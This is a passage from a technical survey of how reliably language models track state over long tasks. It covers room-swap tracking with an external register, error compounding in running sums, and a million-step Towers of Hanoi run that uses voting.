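Writing out each arrangement helps because the model feeds every token it generates back in at the first layer. A 24-layer model that writes down 1,000 successive arrangements can send information through as many as 24,000 layers in sequence. A single token can also encode a whole arrangement, since a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries up to about 17 bits and an arrangement of five objects needs only seven. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a transformer can in principle simulate any finite automaton if the number of reasoning tokens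 grows in proportion to the input length. It could therefore track five objects through a list of swaps of any length.

Training may not find such a procedure. To write arrangement 413, the model needs arrangement 412, which it has just written, and swap 413, which may be tens of thousands of tokens back. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) argues that the operations that break down on longer inputs are retrieving by position and copying arbitrary strings. It proves that, in an idealised model of learning, a transformer with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings is guaranteed to carry its written reasoning over to longer inputs only for problems in TC0. If the conjecture holds, tracking five objects is not in TC0, so the guarantee does not cover it.

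Their remedy is to give every item its own label, so that the model can find it by matching the label instead of counting positions, and to record how each value changes. Longer inputs need more labels. Labels and change records improved length generalisation in small transformers trained from scratch, and also helped existing models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) points to the same weakness in a transformer that simulates programs. The model was trained on Python programs with the value of every variable written out after each command. The test programs shuffled the values of five variables up to 128 times. At each step, the model had to copy out the next command and then write the new values. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 commands, usually because it had miscopied a command. When Rahmani inserted the correct command at each step, the model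 had the right final values 90% of the time after 128 commands.

Reading the next event was therefore harder for this model than updating the state, but the updates weren't perfect either. If errors at different steps are independent, 90% accuracy at 128 steps means about one error in 1,200 steps, and about a 44% chance of completing a thousand steps without an error.

### Running the same layers again

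A model can also gain sequential depth without writing anything, by running some of its layers repeatedly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, turned the middle 8 of Qwen2.5-0.5B's 24 layers into a loop. They trained the model on lists of at most 32 swaps so that each pass through the loop would give the arrangement after one more swap. On lists of 512 swaps, the looped model placed all five objects correctly 95.5% of the time, averaged over six training runs. The same base model, fine-tuned to write every arrangement down, was perfect on lists of up to 32 swaps but fell to 0.8% at 512, the same accuracy as guessing at random among the 120 possible arrangements.

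Two details of the training mattered most. Wang and colleagues trained the model to produce the next arrangement on each pass. When they trained it to produce the final answer on every pass instead, it handled lists at most 8 times the training length. They also rescaled the vectors inside the loop after each pass to the size they had after the first. Without this, the model failed at little more than twice the training length. Rescaling alone did not stop drift in the recurrent networks of Chung and colleagues, so presumably the transformer layers inside this loop also correct some of the drift, though the experiments don't test that.

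The loop has to stop at the right moment. A few extra passes reduced accuracy on the longest lists almost to zero, so the network also had to learn to signal when it was finished. Training was also unreliable. With a 7-billion-parameter model on a related task, the best run was perfect at 16 times the training length, but average accuracy over three runs was 81%.

Zhang and colleagues combine the transformer with a recurrent network. At each token, the upper layers receive their own output from the previous token. After training on lists of 32 swaps, their model reached 97% accuracy on lists of 256, where an ordinary transformer stayed below 1%. Like the LSTM, it is slower to train. In one timing test, training ran more than four times as fast without the feedback. Feeding the output back only once every four tokens recovered about half of that speed, but accuracy on lists of 64 swaps fell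 from 100% to 20%.

### An exact register outside the model

In each of these designs, the network both reads the events and keeps the state. In Lee's design, the network only reads the events, and a small outside program called the register stores the current arrangement as a whole number from 0 to 119. For each event the network reports, the register looks up the next arrangement in a 120-by-120 table. The table contains only whole numbers, so the stored state cannot drift, and the final arrangement is correct if the network reads every event correctly.

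To compare this with reasoning alone, Lee generated Korean documents of 100, 300 or 1,000 numbered lines, five of each length. Each line said that two people had swapped rooms, and an answer counted as correct only if it put all five people in the right rooms. For the register, most models received the document in chunks of 50 lines and listed the pair who swapped in each line. The results for 1,000 swaps were as follows.

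| Model | Documents solved by reasoning alone | Documents solved by reading, with the register |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 5 | not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 5 | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 of 5 | not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
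| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Three of the ten models solved every document by reasoning alone, whereas Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning failed on lists of only two events. This took many tokens. Sonnet generated a median of 27,661 reasoning tokens per document, or about 28 per swap. Nemotron solved none of the documents, partly because it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on each one without giving an answer. Grok's one success is weak evidence that it tracked the swaps, because one of the five documents ended with everyone back where they started, so "nobody moved" would have been the right answer to it.

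All seven models that Lee tested both ways at this length solved all five documents with the register. So did gpt-4.1-mini, an older, smaller model that Lee gave only the reading test. The register was also faster and cheaper. For Sonnet, the median time per document fell from 136.1 to 10.4 seconds and the mean cost from $0.333 to $0.148. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the time fell from 313.5 to 28.0 seconds and the cost from $0.203 to $0.114. Most of the speedup came from reading the chunks at the same time, which is possible because no chunk depends on another. Reading them one after another would have taken about 83 seconds for Sonnet and 151 for Sol.

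Five documents are a small sample, so solving all five rules out only success rates below about 55%, at 95% confidence. Some small models did worse with the register, too. Two models with 4 billion parameters each solved three of the five documents. One had misread 1 swap in 4,950 and the other 2 in 5,000, and each wrong answer came from a single misread pair.

### Certifying whole windows

For a much larger test, Lee used a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, and left its weights unchanged. A small additional network, the selector, takes the numbers from one of the model's middle layers and scores the possible rearrangements at each event. Each input window has 262,140 tokens containing 43,687 events, and it passes only if the selector reads every event correctly. All 299 freshly generated windows passed.

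Even a flawless result doesn't prove that the selector never errs. If each window passes with probability p, then 299 passes in a row happen with probability p^299. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 0.05^(1/299) = 0.990031

Lee certifies with 95% confidence that a new window passes at least 99.0% of the time, because a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance if the true pass rate were any lower. By the horizon formula, this gives a horizon of 43,687 steps at a 99% success rate.

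The calculation treats windows as independent, which is correct because each has its own random seed and its own run of the model. It does not assume that events within a window are independent, an assumption that could be wrong. A selector for another model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, failed on 30 of 299 windows with its errors bunched near the end of the window, so a test on short windows would have missed most of them.

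Lee then repeated the test on a fresh machine, with the same files and 299 new windows. Of these, 298 passed, which lowered the bound to 0.984, below the target of 0.99. In the window that failed, the selector misread event 278. The register was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end of the window, although the selector read every later event correctly.

The cause of the misread is unknown. The wrong rearrangement beat the runner-up by 38.0 points on the selector's scale. The same input can produce slightly different scores on different machines, for reasons covered in the case of one prompt sent a thousand times, and Lee had seen such a lead shift by as much as 46.9 points between two machines. A hardware difference could therefore explain the misread, but nobody ran that window on the original machine.

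The missed target is fairly weak evidence against the selector, because one failure in 299 windows is enough to miss it. A selector with a true pass rate of 99.8% would miss it about 45% of the time. Lee then ran 473 more windows, enough to allow one failure, and 472 passed, for a bound of 0.990010. The run took 54 minutes on one graphics card and cost $0.63. Over all three samples, 1,069 of 1,071 windows passed. Each certificate covers only one model on one machine, with one kind of input at one length.

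In lists of this kind, no later event would correct a misread, so it helps to notice doubtful readings as they happen. When the selector's two best scores are close, Lee's register can keep a set of possible arrangements and apply every later event to each of them. A later statement such as "Cara is in room 2" can narrow the set. In a replay of 24 recorded misreads, the set always contained the true arrangement, and the register never labelled a wrong arrangement as exact. But between 74% and 99.7% of positions in long windows also lost the "exact" label. The method also can't catch a misread when the top score's lead is above the threshold, as it was by a wide margin in a 25th error.

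Lee works for a company, Attractor Dynamics, and has withheld the trained selectors and the recipe for training them. Others can rescore the recorded runs but cannot rerun the certificate.

### Documents without clean events

The room-swap documents can be solved without a language model. A regular expression (a short pattern for matching text) found the names in every line, and a program applied the swaps. Together they solved all 15 documents. At 1,000 swaps, this took about a quarter of a millisecond.

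StateBench, by Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, is a fairer test because its documents come in several formats and other people wrote them. On 30 of its hardest documents, GPT-6 Sol solved none by reasoning alone and all 30 with the register. It also solved 27 by writing a program for the whole task, so the register isn't the only way to solve most of them. A selector trained on two of the formats did no better than guessing on a third.

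A model that reads well is most useful for text that no pattern would match, but the evidence that models can handle such text is weak. Lee collected comments from the public issue trackers of Apache software projects and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to work out which value a field had received. A comment might say only that someone is moving an item to the next release. The model was right on 68.8% of 500 free-form comments, compared with 61.0% for guessing from how often each value occurred in the training projects. With a strict confidence threshold, the model made no errors but gave an answer for only 22 of the 500 comments.

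Mistakes in such a record do less lasting damage than a misread swap, because the next update to the same field overwrites them. Ordinary conversation poses another problem because it often contains no distinct events to extract. On 150 questions about long chat histories, GPT-6.1 Terra was right 94.7% of the time without the register and 86.0% with it. In a test on booking dialogues, withholding uncertain updates lowered the share of turns with every detail right from 62% to 50%. Of the 1,288 updates withheld, 1,162 would have been correct.

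## Keeping a running sum: how a model's own mistakes breed more

In a long conversation, a language model reads its own earlier answers along with each new message. If one of those answers is wrong, the model may build on it, and may also become more likely to make new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no decisions from the model.

They separate planning, which means deciding what steps to take, from execution, which means carrying them out. Many tests of long tasks mix the two, so a failure could come from either. Here the opening message gives the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. Every later message names one or more words, and the model must add their values to a total that starts at zero. Two turns with two words each look like this:

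| Turn | Words | Values | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, coach | 88, −31 | 57 |
| 2 | doubt, cable | −64, −32 | 57 − 96 = −39 |

Suppose the model wrote 58 in turn 1 and −38 in turn 2. The second total is wrong, but the model updated its previous answer correctly, because 58 − 96 = −38. Turn accuracy is the share of updates that are correct in this sense, regardless of earlier mistakes. Task accuracy is the share of runs in which the model has made no mistakes so far.

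### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun argued in a debate at New York University in March 2023 that language models are "doomed" because they are autoregressive, meaning they produce each token from the tokens before it. Suppose each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, independently of the others, and later tokens cannot correct it. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which is the compounding formula with p = 1 − e. For e = 0.01, this is 37% at 100 tokens. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller, but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely."

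Nobody disputes the algebra, but according to Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, it is an open question whether real errors are independent and impossible to recover from. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

An early reply, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, objects to what the argument counts as an error. A long text will almost certainly differ from anything in the training data, but it can still be coherent and true. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) discuss another common defence, that a next-token predictor can in principle represent any distribution of texts, including one without mistakes. They point out that this defence is about what a model could express,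 whereas LeCun's argument is about the small errors existing models make.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context, and propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the much lower error rate of the rest. If k grows more slowly than n, correctness falls more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts. Arbuzov and colleagues present this as a synthesis of other work, and nobody has yet measured all three quantities on one benchmark. The argument also helps least with a ledger, since every entry requires a new total and k therefore grows as fast as the number of entries.

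### Accuracy that falls from turn to turn

The running sum lets researchers check the assumptions one by one. Sinha and colleagues gave seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, one word per turn and allowed no reasoning tokens. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the task accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Reaching 50% at turn 15 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

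Larger models kept the running sum correct for more turns, even when a smaller model from the same family did just as well on the first turn. But turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on, so the error rate was not constant.

The models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up a word or only had to add two numbers, so the individual operations weren't the problem. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

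### Planting errors in the history

Turn accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories had the same number of turns and the same format, so the main difference between them was the share of wrong answers.

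Even with a fully correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

Making models larger fixed only the first problem. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. The proposed explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. The same tendency helps a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. The experiment provides stronger evidence for the effect than for this explanation.

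Earlier errors therefore make new ones more likely, so long runs go worse than first-turn accuracy would suggest. In the linear recurrent memory, by contrast, an old error stayed the same size.

Li and Wang (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, found a related effect in conversations where users reveal a task bit by bit. They replayed finished conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing the model's past replies with neutral text. Performance improved by 0.069 when the neutral text was short and by 0.068 when it was as long as the original replies, so the gain did not come from shortening the conversation. The size of the effect varied between models and tasks.

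Evidence from agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions, is harder to interpret. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a coding system in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. They point out that a hard task could cause both the first failure and the later ones. Planted errors avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which runs get them. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, though they admit that whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

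### Errors that persist and errors that agents repair

A wrong total can also persist without causing new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records and had it number each line of its output. In 20 runs, or 8,000 lines, the model never miscounted. Serval then added 10 to one of the model's past line numbers, at about step 100. In all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number and was still off by 10 twenty steps later. When each message was preceded by a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

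The counter is easier than the running sum, because adding one requires no lookup and may be little more than continuing a pattern. Even so, putting a block of irrelevant text before each message made the count go wrong in all 20 runs.

Agents repair many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained mistakes. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every mistake, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Easier tasks may account for part of the gap, but the 60.0% completion rate shows that agents can still succeed after a mistake, contrary to the assumption in LeCun's formula that every mistake is final.

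Wang and colleagues use a small model with made-up numbers to show how much recovery can matter. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error. A run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good and a chance r of becoming clean again. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if r is zero, compared with about 60% if r is 25%.

With the same numbers, survival drops to 50% after about 44 steps without recovery and about 153 with it. In the long run, survival with recovery still falls exponentially, but by about 0.5% per step instead of 3%. So as long as some errors are irreversible, recovery postpones the failure LeCun predicted but doesn't prevent it. Recovery also does little for someone who needs the right balance after every entry, because the wrong balance has already appeared by the time the system corrects it.

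Agents don't always use the evidence they have, either. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because they studied only failed runs, these figures don't show how often agents recover in general.

### Reasoning tokens, shorter histories and self-checks

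The Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, in which they generate reasoning tokens before each answer. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all were.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the conversation, so the model reasons about each turn from scratch. The reasoning did not refer to earlier totals, which suggests that the models went back to the words and added up the values again.

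Working step by step was not enough on its own, since Gemma3 models with written-out working in their history still got worse as the share of planted errors rose. They were trained differently from the Qwen3 models, and their old working stayed in the conversation, so the comparison can't show which of these two differences matters. Reasoning may also help models repair mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones on step-by-step tasks, although the ordinary models recovered more often on one logic test.

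Removing old reasoning can do harm, however. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, compute MD5 over 196 tool calls. MD5 is a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers from one call to the next. With one provider, 34 of 105 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those were exactly right. The other 71 included loops, early stops and abandoned development runs. When the software removed the model's earlier reasoning, the model usually failed within 24 calls. Several failed runs skipped the same rounds, 40 to 47 of the 64, which independent random errors would be unlikely to cause.

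For the running sum, Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma3 12B only the most recent turns. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it kept the sum accurate. This works because the model needs only the last total and the next word. It would not work for a task that depends on something said fifty turns earlier. Even in the running sum, an error in the last total still carries over.

They also told models to recheck the previous total before each update and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models did better in the early turns but used up their context sooner and then collapsed. Qwen3 models in thinking mode hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Voting among several answers at each turn helped only a little here, though it works much better on the Towers of Hanoi.

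A correct record supplied from outside the model helps far more. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three older models on 100-turn conversations about budgets, stock and similar topics. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, although the questions did not get harder. When an exact program replaced the history with a summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The summary removed the model's old answers, shortened the input and supplied the correct state, so the test doesn't show how much each change contributed. The failures were also hard to notice, because the models' answers stayed much more consistent and coherent than they were accurate.

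### Two thousand additions in one answer

Sinha and colleagues also gave models a whole list of words in a single turn and searched for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without reasoning, could not handle more than six words. These were the results for some of the leading reasoning models of 2025, with the error rate that the compounding formula implies:

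| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet differ by only about 0.04 percentage points in implied step accuracy, but GPT-5 can handle a list five times as long. This is what Sinha and colleagues mean by an illusion of diminishing returns. They use the same formula as LeCun, but he holds the error rate fixed as the task grows, while they let it fall. For horizons to keep doubling, developers have to keep halving the error rate.

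Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from turn to turn, so a short test would have greatly overestimated its horizon. The formula should work better for thinking models, since past mistakes affect them less.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the single-turn figures. Numbers can be added in any order, so a model could sum parts of the list separately and combine the results. In theory, a transformer's fixed number of layers is enough for this, though not for the room swaps. GPT-5's result on a list of 2,176 words therefore doesn't prove that it updated a total 2,176 times in a row. The team repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices, where order matters, and again found that models without reasoning failed almost at once and that reasoning helped a great deal. The multi-turn results are less open to this objection because the words arrive one turn at a time.

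The blog post *AI Hedonic Treadmill* (2025) reports a small independent run of the published code, with 500 words presented ten at a time and reasoning allowed. GLM-4 32B got 93% of runs fully correct, Grok-4-fast 75% and gpt-oss-120b 49%. Newer models probably do much better than the 2025 figures, judging by Lee's room-swap tests.

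## Towers of Hanoi: from collapse to a million correct moves

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, all the others must go to the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move again to get back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so a stack of D disks takes at least

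2^D − 1

moves. That is 31 moves for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

Choosing the moves is easy. For an even number of disks, the player can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg to the right, or from the third peg back to the first, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. As with the running sum, the hard part is tracking the state correctly, which here means knowing which disks are on which peg. A short program can check every move.

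### Apple's study and the replies

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models of early 2025 on the puzzle, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the lists. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. At seven or eight disks the models began to fail, and with a few more they almost never succeeded. Once the puzzle became too hard, they generated fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference.

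Claude's error rate seems to depend on the size of the whole puzzle as well as on the number of moves already made. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate of 1 in 40 moves, Claude would fail more than half of all five-disk puzzles, but it almost always solved them. With twelve disks it failed before move 50, although with ten it had got past move 100.

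Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, attributes the collapse to the length of the answers. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for twelve disks but not thirteen. Lawsen concedes that the models collapsed well before this limit, but argues that they cut their answers short on purpose. In one transcript, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked four models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small.

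In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks but defended the main result. A decision to stop early can't explain a wrong move 40 moves into a list of 255. Random token choice didn't cause the failures either, since DeepSeek-R1's success rate at eight disks fell from 18% with ordinary sampling to zero with greedy decoding.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and started each request from the position that the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies of it that took turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting anywhere. Long answers therefore can't be the whole explanation. (Both replies were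 right about another of Apple's puzzles, in which groups of people cross a river by boat. Some versions had no solution, and Apple later dropped them.)

For Hanoi, "poor execution" describes the results better than "poor reasoning". The models could write a program to solve the puzzle but couldn't carry out the same procedure themselves, even when given the instructions. The program is weak evidence of understanding, however, because it is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times in training. Shojaee and colleagues also count carrying out logical steps as part of reasoning, so the dispute is partly about what "reasoning" means.

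Later models do better, although the published figures are hard to compare. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini alone solved 73% of a set of Hanoi problems of increasing size, and 91% with a method built on PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, one of them Hanoi. Accuracy still fell abruptly beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%. The strongest models of late 2026 can probably go further, since in Lee's tests several of them followed a thousand room swaps without a mistake. But a twenty-disk solution in a single answer would take about ten million tokens, at 10 tokens a move.

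### One call per move

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the twenty-disk puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't use reasoning tokens. Their system, MAKER, calls the model separately for every move. Each prompt contains the rules of the puzzle, the two-rule procedure, the previous move and the current position. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position.

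MAKER passes only that move and position to the next call. Each call excludes the earlier replies, so old mistakes can't make new ones more likely the way they did in the running sum. A wrong position would still carry over, so MAKER has to detect it before going on.

MAKER chooses each move by voting. It gives the model the same prompt several times and counts replies as identical only if they match in both the move and the new position. It accepts a reply as soon as that reply has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, a vote can end 3–0 or 4–1, but at 3–1 it continues.

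Before counting votes, MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens, is in the wrong format, or gives a position that doesn't include each of the twenty disks exactly once. In early experiments, Meyerson and colleagues used a program to repair badly formatted replies, but they found that bad formatting was often a sign of muddled reasoning. Excessive length was another sign, as replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for short replies. In one of the long replies, the model treated a disk that lay under another as free to move. It therefore found three legal moves when the procedure should have left exactly one, and it kept repeating the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

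Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on random samples of moves. The error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks, whereas error rates grew in Apple's study. Some small models were also about as accurate as more expensive reasoning models, so the team could choose a model mainly by price.

### How voting reduces errors

Suppose a reply is right with probability p, and that all wrong replies give the same wrong answer. This is the worst case for voting, because the wrong votes never split. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is

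p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w

Now swap the right and wrong votes. This gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k)

The right answer's sequence is more likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever the value of w. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a mirror image of this kind, so the overall odds in its favour are also (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. Converting the odds to a probability gives

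P(voting picks the right answer) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If moves are independent, raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a run without errors. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 1,048,575 moves, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Error rate per move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | practically zero |
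| 2 | 1 in a million | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Raising k by one cuts the error rate by another factor of about 1,000, which makes up for a task a thousand times as long. A lead of four would be enough for a billion moves and a lead of five for a trillion. In general, to keep the expected number of wrong moves below some small number d over s moves, k must be at least about

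ln(s/d) / ln(p/(1 − p))

The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. A less accurate model gains less from each extra vote: at an error rate of 1 in 10, the factor is 9 instead of 1,000. At that error rate, a 90% chance of a clean million-move run requires a lead of eight votes.

On average, a vote takes about k/(2p − 1) replies. For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the average is 3.006, because nearly every vote ends 3–0. The whole run needs about 3.15 million usable replies.

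Costs can rise steeply if each call handles many moves. If each move is right with probability p, a reply with m moves is entirely right with probability p^m, and two replies count as the same only if they agree on every move. When m is large, most replies contain a mistake, and they rarely match because the mistakes fall in different places. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows in proportion to 1/p^(m−1). At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, handling ten moves per call adds only 1% to the cost, but handling a thousand multiplies it by 2.7, and ten thousand by about 22,000.

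The formula alone is therefore only a weak reason to limit each call to one move. But it assumes p is fixed, and models often become less accurate as a reply gets longer, which is a better reason to keep calls short.

### The run and its hardest move

Meyerson and colleagues set k to 3 and ran the full puzzle, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct. After the third round of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, so the few moves that needed many rounds added almost nothing to the cost.

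Step 10,241 took the most votes, 18. A move with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would almost never need that many. The votes were split among three answers, and for one to finish exactly three votes ahead after 18, between eight and ten must have been wrong, so the model was right only about half the time on this move.

The difficulty came from the prompt listing the disks on the third peg from bottom to top, as 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. In the wrong replies, the model treated 14, the first number, as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. In one version it then put 13 at the start of the list, and in another at the end. MAKER compares positions as well as moves, so it counted these as different answers, which split the votes for the wrong move.

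Meyerson and colleagues drew extra samples afterwards, and the right answer's lead kept growing. But a three-vote lead gives little protection on a move like this. If the model had been right 55% of the time and the wrong replies had all agreed, voting would have picked the right answer only 65% of the time. The error-free run may have involved some luck, and because it was the only full run, MAKER's true success rate on the puzzle remains uncertain.

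Both wrong answers also broke the rules of the puzzle, since one put disk 14 on top of disk 13 and the other put disk 13 on top of disk 2. A program that checked the order of the disks on each peg would have rejected both. The ordering rule is an invariant, and when a task has one this simple, checking it takes less computation than voting. The check wouldn't catch every error, because a legal move can still be wrong.

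### What MAKER needs to be given

MAKER started with a known strategy and a task already divided into steps. Kar and Kumar (2025) object in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks* that the boundaries between steps in real work are irregular and someone has to infer them. They also call the repeated sampling brute force. Anyone who can write the Hanoi strategy into a prompt can also write a program that carries it out without a model. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and use the puzzle only to test execution.

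They also tried a version in which models vote on how to split a problem as well as on the answers. It solved every multiplication problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication, like Towers of Hanoi, has an obvious way to divide it.

MAKER also depends on a complete description of the state. In Hanoi, the position and the previous move contain everything the next call needs. In most other work, each call would have to summarize the state for the next, and the summary might leave something out. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) measured this loss on a ledger task in which some steps depend on much earlier ones, and also measured how quickly one model's accuracy fell as its context filled up. From these measurements, they predicted that splitting the task into five-step pieces would beat a single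 long run on ledgers of more than about ten steps. Splitting did beat the single run at 20, 50 and 100 steps, so the benefit of a fresh context can outweigh the information lost in a summary. They did not test ledgers shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover at ten remains unconfirmed.

Voting requires answers that a program can compare. This is easy in Hanoi, where calls that choose the same move write it the same way, but two correct paragraphs rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing. That model's mistakes would add another source of error.

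### When the votes share an error

The voting formula assumes that errors in replies to the same prompt are independent. In Anchan and Sen's simplest example of dependent errors, with probability ρ all the votes on a question are right or wrong together, and otherwise they are independent. The error rate then can't fall below ρ times the error rate of a single reply, however many votes there are. If a model errs once in 1,000 moves, ρ must be no more than about 1 in 10,000 for a 90% chance of completing a million moves without an error.

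The pilot test for MAKER was far too small to establish that errors are independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, gpt-4.1-mini never made an error on the same move twice. But at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, so finding none in common rules out only the possibility that more than about a quarter of errors are shared. The full run contained shared errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The number was much higher under the more lenient early settings, and discarding long and badly formatted replies reduced it.

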